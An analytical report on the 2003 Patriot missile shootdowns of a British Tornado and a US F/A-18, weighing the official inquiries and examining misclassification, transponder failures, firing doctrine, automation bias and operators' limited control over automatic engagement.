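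One finding about the crews' training can easily be mistaken for two. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2004 that Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Three years later, Hawley described Patriot's culture as one of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in quotation marks but without a citation. He notes that such phrases come from the classified reports. The wording is so close that both versions probably come from one source, perhaps the British board's full report or an American report that the British had seen. The words "without question", which make the criticism harsher, are not in the British summary.

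The reviewers reached their judgements more independently than they gathered their evidence. The task force finished its work in June 2004, four months before the laboratory briefed Vane, so it can't have taken its conclusions from that briefing. The Army board doesn't seem to have followed Hawley either. He recalls discussing the board's findings with the officer who had led the inquiry before giving him the 1992 paper. A technical specialist from the inquiry later told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF". Hawley is the only source for this account, which reflects well on him, but if it is accurate, the board had reached its conclusions before its leader read the paper.

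The British board was the closest to an outside check. It answered to a different government, had its own physical evidence and had no Patriot programme to protect. It did have an interest in how much blame fell on the RAF, yet it listed the Tornado's faulty IFF and misleading instructions to British aircrew among the causes. The F/A-18 shootdown had no comparable outside inquiry, and the public account depends on Central Command's summary, Hawley and unnamed Army sources in the press.

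Ding argues more generally that military boards of inquiry tend not to examine how a system was designed, because their members are typically operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. His clearest example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The 153-page official report on the shootdown never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

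Ding's argument only partly fits the Patriot reviews. Central Command's summary, as the press reported it, is about operators' mistakes. But the RAF board criticised the criteria programmed into Patriot's computer, and the Defense Science Board the software and displays. Ding's point about the contractor is better supported. The British summary doesn't mention Raytheon, and the Defense Science Board's mentions it only in the task force's list of briefings.

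Ding did his own interviews and archival research, but his account of the Patriot cases relies heavily on Hawley and the official reviews, so it adds little independent evidence about the shootdowns. He also wrongly attributes all three friendly-fire incidents to Patriot and says the F-16 destroyed the battery, when it damaged the battery's radar.

### Negligence and discipline

Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado and killed two allied airmen. According to American Forces Press Service, investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Nobody had been charged or disciplined. The Ministry of Defence also stated that the crew had complied with the rules. But the British board counted those rules among the causes of the accident, because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that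 looked like an anti-radiation missile.

The findings on the F/A-18 were less favourable. NBC News Clone quotes Central Command's summary as citing a breach of launch procedures. Central Command gave no details, so the public doesn't know who broke which procedure or whether following it would have saved White. Even so, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't want anyone punished and didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

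According to Hawley, the Army board recommended action against one person, the tactical director. It wanted a general to reprimand him for not terminating the engagement. The board believed he had enough evidence to do so after the missiles had been launched.

Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged it. The timing supports his argument, because the tactical director would have had only the few seconds between launch and impact to doubt a track that operators at several stations believed in, check it and order an abort.

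The board's position has some support, though. By Riggs's account, the officers at Alpha Battery avoided a similar mistake that night by checking a track's flight data. But they had more time, and they checked before launching rather than after. The case for blaming the tactical director would be stronger if it were about what he failed to check before he gave the order about the launchers. Only the classified report would show whether the board also considered that.

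The reprimand was probably never issued. The recommendation probably came before December, since the laboratory was already reading the boards' papers in the summer of 2004. In December, the spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. But she was speaking for Central Command, and the Army could have acted separately. The Army can also issue a reprimand administratively, which she might not have counted as discipline. Hawley, the only public source for the recommendation, doesn't say what became of it.

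## Why did Patriot take friendly aircraft for missiles?

No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that any aircraft in the sky was therefore almost by definition American or British. But in both shootdowns, Patriot's software had labelled the aircraft a missile.

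Three safeguards could have stopped a Patriot crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. Patriot's software could have classified the track correctly, the aircraft could have identified itself by radio, or someone with a wider view of the sky could have corrected the crew. All three failed for the Tornado, and the British board explained why in some detail. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to explain because accounts differ on whether the radars were tracking Nathan White's aircraft.

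### Criteria broad enough to fit a Tornado

According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. Engineers who don't know which enemy a battery will face have good reason to cover every missile it might meet, but broader criteria are also likely to fit more aircraft.

The Tornado's flight path met the criteria when it began its descent to land at Ali Al Salem. An aircraft losing height as it flies towards a battery can look like an incoming missile. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

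The board concluded that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Its public summary doesn't list Iraq's anti-radiation missiles or show that criteria fitted to them would have excluded a descending Tornado, so readers can't check that conclusion. Tighter criteria also carry a risk, because a battery could miss a weapon that intelligence agencies didn't know about. The risk was small in this war because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq had no aircraft in the air. But a crew could rely on that only if someone kept it informed, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had poor contact with its headquarters.

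It isn't clear whether anyone in the field could have narrowed the criteria. Crews load settings called "initialization tabular data" when they start Patriot. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from the U.S. Army's air defence school, reports that soldiers had little general knowledge of where these settings came from or how they affected the air battle. The paper doesn't specify whether the missile criteria were among these settings. If they were, few soldiers would have known enough to question them.

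US Central Command blamed the misclassification on the failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and named the wide classification criteria and the weak rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The British explanation is better, because the software classifies an aircraft that gives no reply as a missile only if its flight path also fits the criteria. The transponder still mattered, since the board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

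### Was the F/A-18's missile track real?

The track was White's aircraft according to Central Command, but a false track caused by electromagnetic interference according to Hawley. Such interference occurs when a radar picks up signals from other transmitters. If the radar's computer treats those signals as echoes, it can open a track where nothing is flying.

There is plenty of evidence that Patriot produced false tracks in 2003. Riggs and his television crew saw false missile tracks on the battalion's displays in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers told him they had never seen anything like them, and an officer was writing daily reports about the problem to higher command. The battalion commander demanded that a Raytheon representative tell him what was wrong. Raytheon's on-site trainer couldn't get the system to reproduce the tracks, so crews couldn't practise on them.

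*"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a post on a military news site, quotes Riggs's finding that such tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. It also quotes an air battle log from the third day of the war, about 12 hours before the Tornado was shot down. According to the log, one battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override." The log also records that Space Command, which helps detect missile launches, confirmed that the track was spurious.

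If the log is genuine, Patriot had fired at a false track eleven days before White died. But the claim comes from a single log entry that a reporter obtained and a blog repeated. Hawley's count of engagements doesn't include it, and the Defense Science Board doesn't mention it in its public summary.

The command in charge of the Patriots also took interference seriously. Its history, according to the Arms Control Association, describes a "cluttered cyberspace" in which signals from the coalition's own equipment confused radars and communications. The command recommended analyzing the problem and developing new tactics to deal with it, partly because American forces in South Korea also had Patriots. The problem dated back to at least the 1991 war. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes Patriots firing at phantom targets in that war and links this to noise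 from American equipment.

All this makes Hawley's explanation plausible, but most of it is about false tracks in general. There are four reasons to think the track on 2 April followed a real aircraft.

- Central Command's investigators reported that two batteries in different places had detected the object within seconds of each other. Interference at one radar wouldn't normally cause that, although one battery's false track could have reached the others through the battalion.
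- Riggs's sources said the symbol looked unlike any false track the crew had seen.
- Hawley's version needs a large coincidence. The interceptors had to fly towards an empty point in the sky and find White's aircraft close enough to hit.
- The two tracks that Riggs's sources described at the control station match the two F/A-18s in the area. The simplest explanation is that each track was one of the jets.

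The last point isn't conclusive, because two aircraft flying close together can appear as a single track. It also depends entirely on unnamed sources. But Riggs's reporting includes other cases of Patriot showing real aircraft as ballistic missiles. At Camp Virginia in Kuwait, he saw a Raytheon employee burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" while soldiers watched an apparent missile on their screens. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. His *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) describes both kinds of error, missiles that didn't exist and American aircraft that appeared as missiles.

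Nobody has publicly explained how Patriot could mistake a fighter for a ballistic missile, which is the main weakness of Central Command's version. A ballistic missile is much faster than a fighter and follows a different path. Coyle thought the system should have been able to tell relatively slow aircraft from fast rockets.

Combining the two explanations would fill this gap. Interference could have corrupted the radar data on White's aircraft, so that Patriot was tracking a real object but calculating the wrong speed or path. John Pike, who runs the research group GlobalSecurity.org, suggested something similar to Riggs. He thought that every radar was reporting a separate track and that the excess data had confused the computer. The command's history, as the Arms Control Association describes it, is also compatible with the combined explanation, because it lists interference only as a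 possible contributor.

On the public evidence, the track probably did follow White's aircraft, and interference may have made it look like a missile. It is hard to be more confident without recorded data from the battalion.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If interference creates false tracks, engineers need to keep the signals apart or filter them out, but if the software misreads good data from a real aircraft, they need to change its tests for a missile. IFF can help only when there is an aircraft to reply, so a pilot flying near a false track can still be in danger even if the transponder works perfectly.

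### The Tornado's silent transponder

The RAF board thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason the Tornado's IFF did not respond. That would also explain why the crew noticed nothing wrong, because investigators found that the cockpit might not display certain power failures.

Early reports blamed the two airmen. Riggs mentions published accounts that they had failed to turn on the IFF, and soldiers in Echo Battery first heard that the dead crew were at fault. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, either deliberately or by accident. It also ruled out external damage.

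The battery had no Mode 1 codes, and the board counted this as another contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. This is hard to reconcile with the power failure, because a transponder without power couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either. The codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4, and the lack of any firm evidence of a reply during the mission points towards a wider fault. The missing codes weakened the battery's defences against a mistake, but they may not have affected the outcome that night.

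Aircrew had a procedure for flying with failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading, though the summary doesn't explain how. Nobody on the ground or in the air seems to have told the crew that their aircraft wasn't replying. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that a control authority check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, which would have caught a fault already present by then.

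### Did Mode 4 fail more widely?

The Defense Science Board went much further than the British, concluding that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. It wrote that this was no great surprise, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, but it remained puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix.

The loss of the Tornado is weak evidence for such a general verdict, because one broken transponder in about 41,000 flights is almost no guide to how often Mode 4 failed. The fault may not have been in Mode 4 itself, since the likely cause was a power supply.

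The F/A-18 shootdown adds little evidence because Central Command's summary, as the press reported it, doesn't mention whether anyone interrogated White's aircraft or whether its transponder worked. Riggs's sources said the batteries' radars were clearly showing friendly aircraft in the region at the time, so at least some identification was working. The Los Angeles Times argued soon afterward that a simple transponder fault was unlikely to explain three separate incidents. That inference was reasonable but wrong about the Tornado. No public evidence supports a transponder fault in the other two cases.

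The better evidence comes from exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, which rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". Exercises and tests in Southwest Asia had shown that crews could positively identify too small a share of aircraft, which the briefing attributed to "too many points of failure". The briefing also said that so many stations were sending IFF requests that the transponders became overloaded, a problem that did not involve broken equipment.

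Overload would be a serious problem in a war like this one, because a large coalition has more radars and aircraft sending identification requests. The identification system may therefore work worst when the sky is most crowded, which a test of one aircraft against one battery wouldn't reveal.

The task force also spent most of a meeting in February 2004 on IFF, hearing from the Navy's aviation engineers, the National Security Agency and the Center for Naval Analyses. At its last meeting it reviewed a briefing on the war by the Army's lessons-learned centre. If this was the briefing that Government Executive had reported, the two sources partly overlap.

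The general verdict that the system performed "very poorly" is therefore credible, but it rests much more on the exercises and briefings than on the Tornado shootdown. Neither the Defense Science Board's summary nor the reported briefing gives the percentage of aircraft that replied, so we don't know how often the system failed. "Very poorly" could mean that it missed one aircraft in twenty or one in two.

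Even a fairly good IFF system would have left many friendly aircraft unidentified. If only one flight in 1,000 had a failed transponder, about 41 friendly flights would have crossed the region unable to reply. Because some friendly aircraft are likely not to reply in any large operation, Patriot needed a way to recognise them without IFF. Its software instead counted the lack of a reply as one more sign of a missile.

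### A battery on its own

The crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider air picture because a shipment of communications equipment was late. The RAF board suspected that the missing equipment had also made it harder for the battery to get its Mode 1 codes.

Even with better equipment, the crew might not have had a complete picture. According to the Defense Science Board, the data links between Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were inadequate, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The board said people tend to assume that air defence systems routinely share data.

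Two radars will usually report slightly different positions for the same aircraft, so when they share data, a computer has to decide whether the reports describe one object or two. This is called track correlation. If the computer gets it wrong, one aircraft can appear twice, or the system can fail to match a friendly aircraft's record to the unknown track on a battery's screen. A friendly label from an AWACS helps a Patriot crew only if the system attaches it to the right track.

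The Defense Science Board judged that the armed forces lacked both the links and the means to do this reliably. Coyle had reported related problems in 1995, when, according to Government Executive, he found that the services used different message formats, standards and terminology, and matched tracks in different ways. Policy may have added to the difficulty. Judging by its title, a briefing to the task force by an analyst from the Center for Naval Analyses covered a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and limits in Pentagon regulations on track correlation.

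Outside information was especially useful for identifying false ballistic missile tracks. In the log that Riggs obtained, Space Command confirmed that a track was spurious, but this didn't prevent the launch. The U.S. Army's information paper lists a failure to receive missile warnings over two of the networks meant to carry them, and criticises the lack of emphasis on connecting Patriot to the wider data network in Kuwait.

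However, according to the same paper, Patriot would probably be the only system to detect some short-range ballistic missiles. A crew that waited for other sensors to confirm every track might therefore have let a real missile through.

Patriot units shared their experience as poorly as their radar data. According to an Army briefing that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The Army's information paper describes the same failure to share information about anomalies between Jordan, Kuwait and the air headquarters in Saudi Arabia. Both documents come from the Army's air defence organisation and may draw on the same reports. White's father also complained that nobody had warned pilots that friendly aircraft were appearing as missiles.

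The Army's lessons-learned briefing concluded that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." This probably means that batteries should not fight without their links to battalion. It looks like advice about automation in Government Executive, which quotes it directly after a recommendation to operate the systems manually.

The battery that fired at White was in contact with its battalion and other batteries, so isolation can't explain both shootdowns. Agreement among these stations made the mistake look more credible. Stations running similar software can share the same error, so their reports are a useful check on each other only if they are unlikely to make the same error at the same time.

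The following day, according to Riggs's sources, Echo Battery's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the crew had lost contact with the battalion's control station. They were allowed to fire on their own authority but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If so, the crew avoided a much worse disaster than the one the night before, which had involved a crew that was still in contact with the control station.

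### The route home

Airspace planners could have reduced the danger by keeping friendly aircraft away from the batteries. The RAF board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. But if the planners had taken account of the Patriots' positions and the areas their missiles could reach when writing those procedures, the aircraft might have flown a different route.

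This finding contradicts an early report in Government Executive, which wrote in July 2003 that the Tornado had reportedly failed to re-enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board's conclusion deserves more weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, although its summary mentions only speed and height, not a cleared zone.

Routing procedures also contributed to the misclassification, because they helped determine where and how the Tornado descended, and its descent matched the criteria for a missile. Following them took the aircraft towards a battery whose software could mistake a descending jet for a missile. The board blamed a breakdown in planning and communication.

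The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are routes reserved for friendly aircraft. The Army's lessons-learned briefing also favoured "procedural" identification, which uses an aircraft's position and behaviour to help show that it is friendly. A corridor can protect an aircraft without a working transponder, but only if the pilot stays inside it, Patriot crews know where it is, and Patriot measures the aircraft's position correctly. An enemy could also exploit the corridor, though this mattered little while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground.

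### How rare were the errors?

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, so the risk to a pilot was about one in 20,500 per sortie. But two of the eleven US Patriot engagements, or 18%, were mistakes.

The figures are so far apart because Iraq fired few missiles at the defended areas while the coalition flew tens of thousands of flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, though dividing 41,000 flights by nine missiles gives closer to 4,600. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine and made the same two errors, only about 2% of its engagements would have been mistaken, even though the software would have been no better.

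| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shootdowns per coalition sortie | 2 in 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| The same, if half the sorties passed a US battery | 2 in 20,500 | 1 in 10,250 |
| Shootdowns per possible pairing of a sortie and a fire unit | 2 in 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |
| Share of US engagements | 2 in 11 | 18% |

The per-sortie figure understates the risk to aircraft that came within range of a US battery, because it also counts sorties that did not. Some aircraft flew over parts of Iraq with no Patriots, and others passed only allied ones. Nobody has published the number that came within range of a US battery. If it was half the total, the risk to those aircraft was twice the per-sortie figure.

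The Defense Science Board instead considered how often Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft. It put the number "in the millions", so that even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. It doesn't show the calculation, but multiplying 41,000 flights by its 60 fire units gives 2.46 million. That total is far too high, because it assumes every fire unit could have observed every flight. Even so, a weapon that observes friendly aircraft this often needs an extremely low error rate.

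An average of no more than 0.1 false engagements in a campaign of this size would mean roughly a one-in-ten chance of having any. Meeting that target would require a rate no higher than one false engagement in 410,000 sorties, a twentieth of the 2003 rate. If only half the sorties came near a US battery, the target for those flights would be one in 205,000.

Two events are too few to measure the rate precisely. If the shootdowns were independent chance events, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one shootdown in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. That assumption is doubtful because faults in shared software and procedures can affect many flights at once.

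The 18% is also based on an uncertain number of engagements. If the log of the launch at a false track is genuine, there were at least twelve engagements, and three of them, or 25%, were mistakes. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* also gives three out of twelve, but seems to get that figure by counting the F-16, which no Patriot fired at. One briefing to the Defense Science Board covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15", so there were at least fifteen volleys, though some may have been repeat shots at the same target or shots by allied batteries.

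False engagements were much rarer than false classifications because crews or commanders caught nearly all of the errors before launch. Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks and two occasions on which soldiers nearly fired at an F/A-18. Real ballistic missiles were so few that a missile symbol on a Patriot screen was probably wrong more often than right. The rate of one in 20,500 therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and the people, and the software's own error rate was much higher.

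A target of one in 410,000 would be very hard to verify. Even if Patriot made no mistakes, testers would need about 1.2 million sorties to show with 95% confidence that it had met the target, which is thirty times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

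## Why did crews and commanders trust the automatic engagement process?

Crews or commanders caught nearly all of Patriot's classification errors before launch, but they missed the two that led to the shootdowns. To explain why, the reviewers looked mainly at what the Army had taught crews to do when a missile symbol appeared, and at how little had to happen between the symbol's appearance and a launch.

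### Firing doctrine and rules of engagement

The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the RAF board counted this doctrine among the causes of the Tornado's loss. These habits make sense against a ballistic missile that may arrive within a minute or two, but together they leave little room for correcting an error. Firing early gives up time in which the track might change, and a crew that trusts the system has little reason to spend that time checking.

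The rules of engagement, which the board listed as a separate cause, allowed a battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. Such rules can require evidence beyond the computer's label before a crew fires. The Ministry of Defence mentions no such requirement except an IFF interrogation, which added little because the software also treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile.

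In practice, the rule let the crew fire at almost anything the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile. A defence official said the crew had followed a strict computerised procedure for telling coalition aircraft from missiles, according to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

A stricter rule could have required the battalion's consent, or a report that an Iraqi aircraft able to launch such a missile was in the air. Either requirement would probably have saved the Tornado. But a battery needs good communications to follow such a rule, and this one had only a radio relay through its neighbour. Under the stricter rule, a battery that lost contact might have been unable to defend itself against a real missile.

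### A protocol for heavier attacks

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need such a design, but judged it a poor match for the 30 days of war in Iraq.

In a heavy attack, most missile symbols would represent real missiles, and time spent checking one would leave less for the others. Trusting the software would usually make sense, even if it was sometimes wrong. In Iraq, crews engaged a ballistic missile about once every three days, while the coalition flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day. A missile symbol was therefore much weaker evidence of a real missile, and crews rarely faced several missiles at once.

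Crews still had very little time to assess each missile, which is the usual argument for automatic mode. The task force, however, defended automation by citing heavy attacks, in which a crew can't examine every track. That defence doesn't show that a crew facing one missile needed the computer to fire without approval.

Before the war, commanders couldn't know how many missiles Iraq would fire, and they had to plan for chemical warheads. Starting in automatic mode was therefore more defensible than staying in it after Patriot shot down the Tornado. By then they knew that the system could mistake a friendly jet for a missile, and Iraq's air force had not appeared.

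Hawley quotes the task force's full report as recommending "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", with changes that would let operators understand and control an engagement as it developed.

### The laboratory's chain of causes

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory began its explanation with the design of the operator's job. The first link in its causal diagram is "undisciplined automation", which means automating functions and using them without due regard for the effect on human performance. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which in Patriot's automatic mode was supervising the system.

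According to Hawley, designers and testers gave little explicit attention to which tasks were left to the crew, whether people could do them or how to train for them. They also neglected how reliably the crew and computer would make decisions together.

Hawley and colleagues explain why the tasks automation leaves to people often make a bad job. These tasks can overload an operator or leave too little to do. Research cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. The tasks may also fit together poorly. An operator who handles only fragments of a process can't easily learn how the computer gets from its inputs to its conclusions, and so has trouble recognising when a conclusion is wrong.

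Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers didn't fully fix this, and the warnings didn't reach crew training or battle procedures. Developers hoped that better technology, including artificial intelligence, would solve the problem. In the meantime, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, although nobody had tested whether they could. Crews couldn't do so reliably without being told which mistakes to expect.

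The diagram next shows what the Army board called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley traces much of this to the 1991 war, when Patriot seemed to do well against Scuds. Afterwards the air defence branch accepted the developers' lack of urgency about misclassification, and crews still believed that the system wouldn't mistake an aircraft for a missile. Crews found it harder to question that belief because their training relied on rote drills and inexperienced soldiers held key positions.

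In Hawley's account, the last cause before the shootdowns was automation misuse, which means relying on an automated system more than its performance warrants. He takes the term from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. He blames one form of it, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation uncritically and pay less attention to evidence against it. A biased crew may therefore accept a wrong recommendation without looking for the evidence that would change its decision.

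### Why the laboratory looked past the crews

Hawley later reduced the chain to two themes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011): undisciplined automation during development and crews' misuse of automation. He traced both to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before the war.

Part of his reason is that the crews had acted as trained, so replacing them would have put other soldiers with the same training in front of the same displays. Their job had also changed gradually. Over 25 years, engineers added automation to deal with new threats, and operators moved from controlling engagements to supervising them. No single upgrade forced the Army to rethink the job, so its training, procedures and methods of evaluation stayed much as they were.

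This explanation is persuasive, but it doesn't mean the shootdowns were inevitable. According to Riggs, Alpha Battery held fire on 2 April and Echo Battery held fire the next day. These soldiers belonged to the same branch and had presumably learned the same doctrine. Alpha had more time, and Echo no longer trusted the system, which suggests that conditions mattered at least as much as the soldiers' character.

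Later decisions deserve scrutiny alongside the early design decisions. Patriot's developers had supplied a semi-automatic mode, and the Army's original guidance was to avoid the automatic one. Commanders in 2003 departed from that guidance, and senior headquarters decided when a crew could fire without permission. Hawley criticizes commanders too, but the phrase "undisciplined automation" can lead readers to think mainly of engineers.

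### The launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, some units kept their launchers on standby in automatic mode. Commanders could then only hold back every shot or let the computer fire the next one. They could not approve or reject a particular track.

The table shows what would happen when a track that met the firing criteria was already on the display.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers brought to ready |
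|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

With the launchers on standby, nothing fires in either mode, so officers could go for days without any practical reminder of which mode the batteries were in. The difference appeared only when someone readied a launcher, and by then a missile might already be on its way.

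Launcher status was also used both to prepare the equipment and to give consent to fire. An officer was most likely to order the launchers to ready when a possible missile appeared, so the safeguard tended to disappear when he needed it. In Hawley's account of 2 April, this is how the tactical director ordered a launch without meaning to.

In a 2005 paper, Hawley and colleagues gave design advice that would have exposed the weakness. They wrote that a system should tolerate common slips, make the consequences of an action clear, and leave no doubt about whether a person or the computer is responsible for it. Their example is software that shows "Are you sure?" before carrying out a command. A warning that readying a launcher would fire at a waiting track might have given the battalion a second chance. The paper doesn't apply this advice to the F/A-18 shootdown, but it clearly fits.

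Semi-automatic mode offered the approval step that commanders seem to have wanted. Hawley doesn't say why they didn't use it. They may have feared that it would be too slow against a ballistic missile, but standby also required an order before anything could fire. Standby may not have saved any time, and it left commanders unable to approve one track at a time.

In the 2011 article, Hawley called standby "not a good solution", and the Army later added a control named Weapon Safe that requires explicit consent. His accounts disagree about when the standby practice began. The 2011 article places it after both shootdowns, but his 2017 account places it after the Tornado shootdown and connects it to the F/A-18 shootdown. If the practice began only after 2 April, it couldn't have contributed to White's death.

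The 2017 sequence of events is more likely to be right, because Riggs's sources, speaking within a year of the war, also described an order about launchers immediately before the shots. The two versions may be compatible if a few units began using standby in March and the practice became common later. In both accounts Hawley writes that people "apparently" wanted a second look, so he seems to be inferring their motive. He attributes it to crews in one account and commanders in the other.

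### Did the crews trust the system too much?

Hawley and colleagues drew their ideas about over-trust from research on pilots, industrial operators and other people who supervise machines. That research makes it plausible that Patriot crews relied too heavily on the system, but nobody measured the crews' trust. To show over-reliance, researchers would need to know how often the software was right and how far the crews depended on it, and no public source gives either figure for 2003.

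Researchers could test this trust directly by putting Patriot crews in a simulator with a mix of real missiles, false tracks and misclassified aircraft. They could then compare how often crews accepted the computer's label with how often it was correct. A test after the war could reveal a bias among similar crews, but it couldn't show what the soldiers on duty had been thinking.

Obedience explains the Tornado shootdown about as well as automation bias does, since the British and American investigators both found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. Those rules made the computer's label sufficient grounds for firing, so a soldier who privately doubted the software might also have fired. The crew's decision to fire is therefore not enough to establish that they trusted the computer.

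The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the crew trusted the computer too much, the Army should teach operators when to doubt it. But if they were following orders, this training would help little until commanders changed the rules. The two causes overlap because, under Army doctrine, crews were supposed to trust the system. The excessive trust may have been more a problem of the Army as an organisation than of the individuals in the van.

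General Vane's original concern, a lack of vigilance, is a weaker explanation. Neither crew seems to have missed a signal through boredom. They saw the missile symbol and acted on it. The problem was that they didn't or couldn't check it. A more alert crew with the same training might have fired sooner.

The diagnosis fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well if Hawley's later account is right. Commanders had already shown some distrust by putting the launchers on standby, and the tactical director hadn't decided to shoot but misunderstood what his order would do. Central Command's version, in which operators at three stations grew more confident that they were seeing the same missile, is closer to automation bias. In either version, nobody checked the track's flight data in time, which is the sort of monitoring failure the laboratory meant.

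Another difficulty is why crews kept using automatic mode if they knew the radar had problems. Bertuccelli (2004), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this question in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*. His presentation relied on open sources and is weak evidence about what crews did, but the question is a good one. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a machine less after it failed and were slow to trust it again, so crews who had seen many false tracks should have become more sceptical.

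Crews and commanders may have trusted the automatic process partly because one possible mistake would kill far more people than the other. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If an interceptor always works, firing reduces the expected number of deaths whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *p* is the chance that a track is a real missile, *M* is the number of deaths if the crew lets a real missile through, and *F* is the number of deaths if it fires at a friendly aircraft.

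If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill ten, firing reduces the expected number of deaths whenever the chance that the track is a real missile is above about 1%. A crew could believe that 98% of missile symbols were false and still have a reason to fire at each one. If the missile would kill 20 people and the aircraft carries only a pilot, the threshold is about 5%. Firing at a doubtful track therefore doesn't prove that a crew had blind faith in the software.

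This defence is much weaker for the Tornado, because an anti-radiation missile threatens a radar rather than a crowded camp. If the missile would kill all three people in the control van, and the aircraft carries two, the threshold for firing rises to 40%. Losing a radar could also expose troops to ballistic missiles, which would lower the threshold. But Iraq had no aircraft in the air to launch an anti-radiation missile, so the chance that the target was one was probably tiny.

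The British board found that the crew had trained on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, so they may not have known how unlikely the threat was. If so, their most important error was misjudging the enemy threat, and the software's label misled them largely because nobody had given them a reason to find it surprising.

### One minute or less than ten seconds?

The RAF board estimated about one minute for the Tornado decision, while Hawley's less well supported figure is under ten seconds. Both could be correct if the crew had a minute and used only a few seconds of it. No source reports this, but it would fit a doctrine of early engagement. The board also thought that a delay would probably have changed the classification, which suggests that the crew had time to spare.

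Bertuccelli's rough timeline for a Patriot engagement allows 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the track, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Both disputed figures are therefore close to the range he considered normal, though he doesn't apply the timeline to the Tornado.

The press report in the AI Incident Database gives little support to the British figure. It puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit and describes that distance as one minute's flying time. Covering 16 miles in a minute requires 960 miles per hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for an aircraft returning to land. At 500 miles per hour, the distance would take nearly two minutes. The reporter may have taken the one-minute figure from the board's summary. The figure also describes how far away the aircraft was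 when the missile hit, after the crew had made its decision.

In one minute, operators could interrogate the track again, check its recent speed and height, and watch whether it kept coming towards them. They might also reach the neighbouring battery by radio, though relaying a message to battalion could take most of that minute. If the crew did have a minute, the Army's doctrine discouraged a review they had time to make.

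Ten seconds is enough for an operator to read a symbol and accept or reject it, but hardly enough to find new evidence. The operator might still recognise an obvious mistake, especially after good training, but would add little protection with only the computer's label to go on. Most of the protection for friendly aircraft would therefore have to come earlier, from stricter rules, safer flight routes or tighter criteria for classifying a target as a missile.

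More time doesn't guarantee a useful check either. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that an operator must understand how the system chooses targets and what its weaknesses are, know enough about the wider situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision. Even with a minute to decide, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had little basis for scrutiny, because it lacked a full picture of the airspace and, if Hawley is right about the missing warnings, an adequate understanding of the software's errors.

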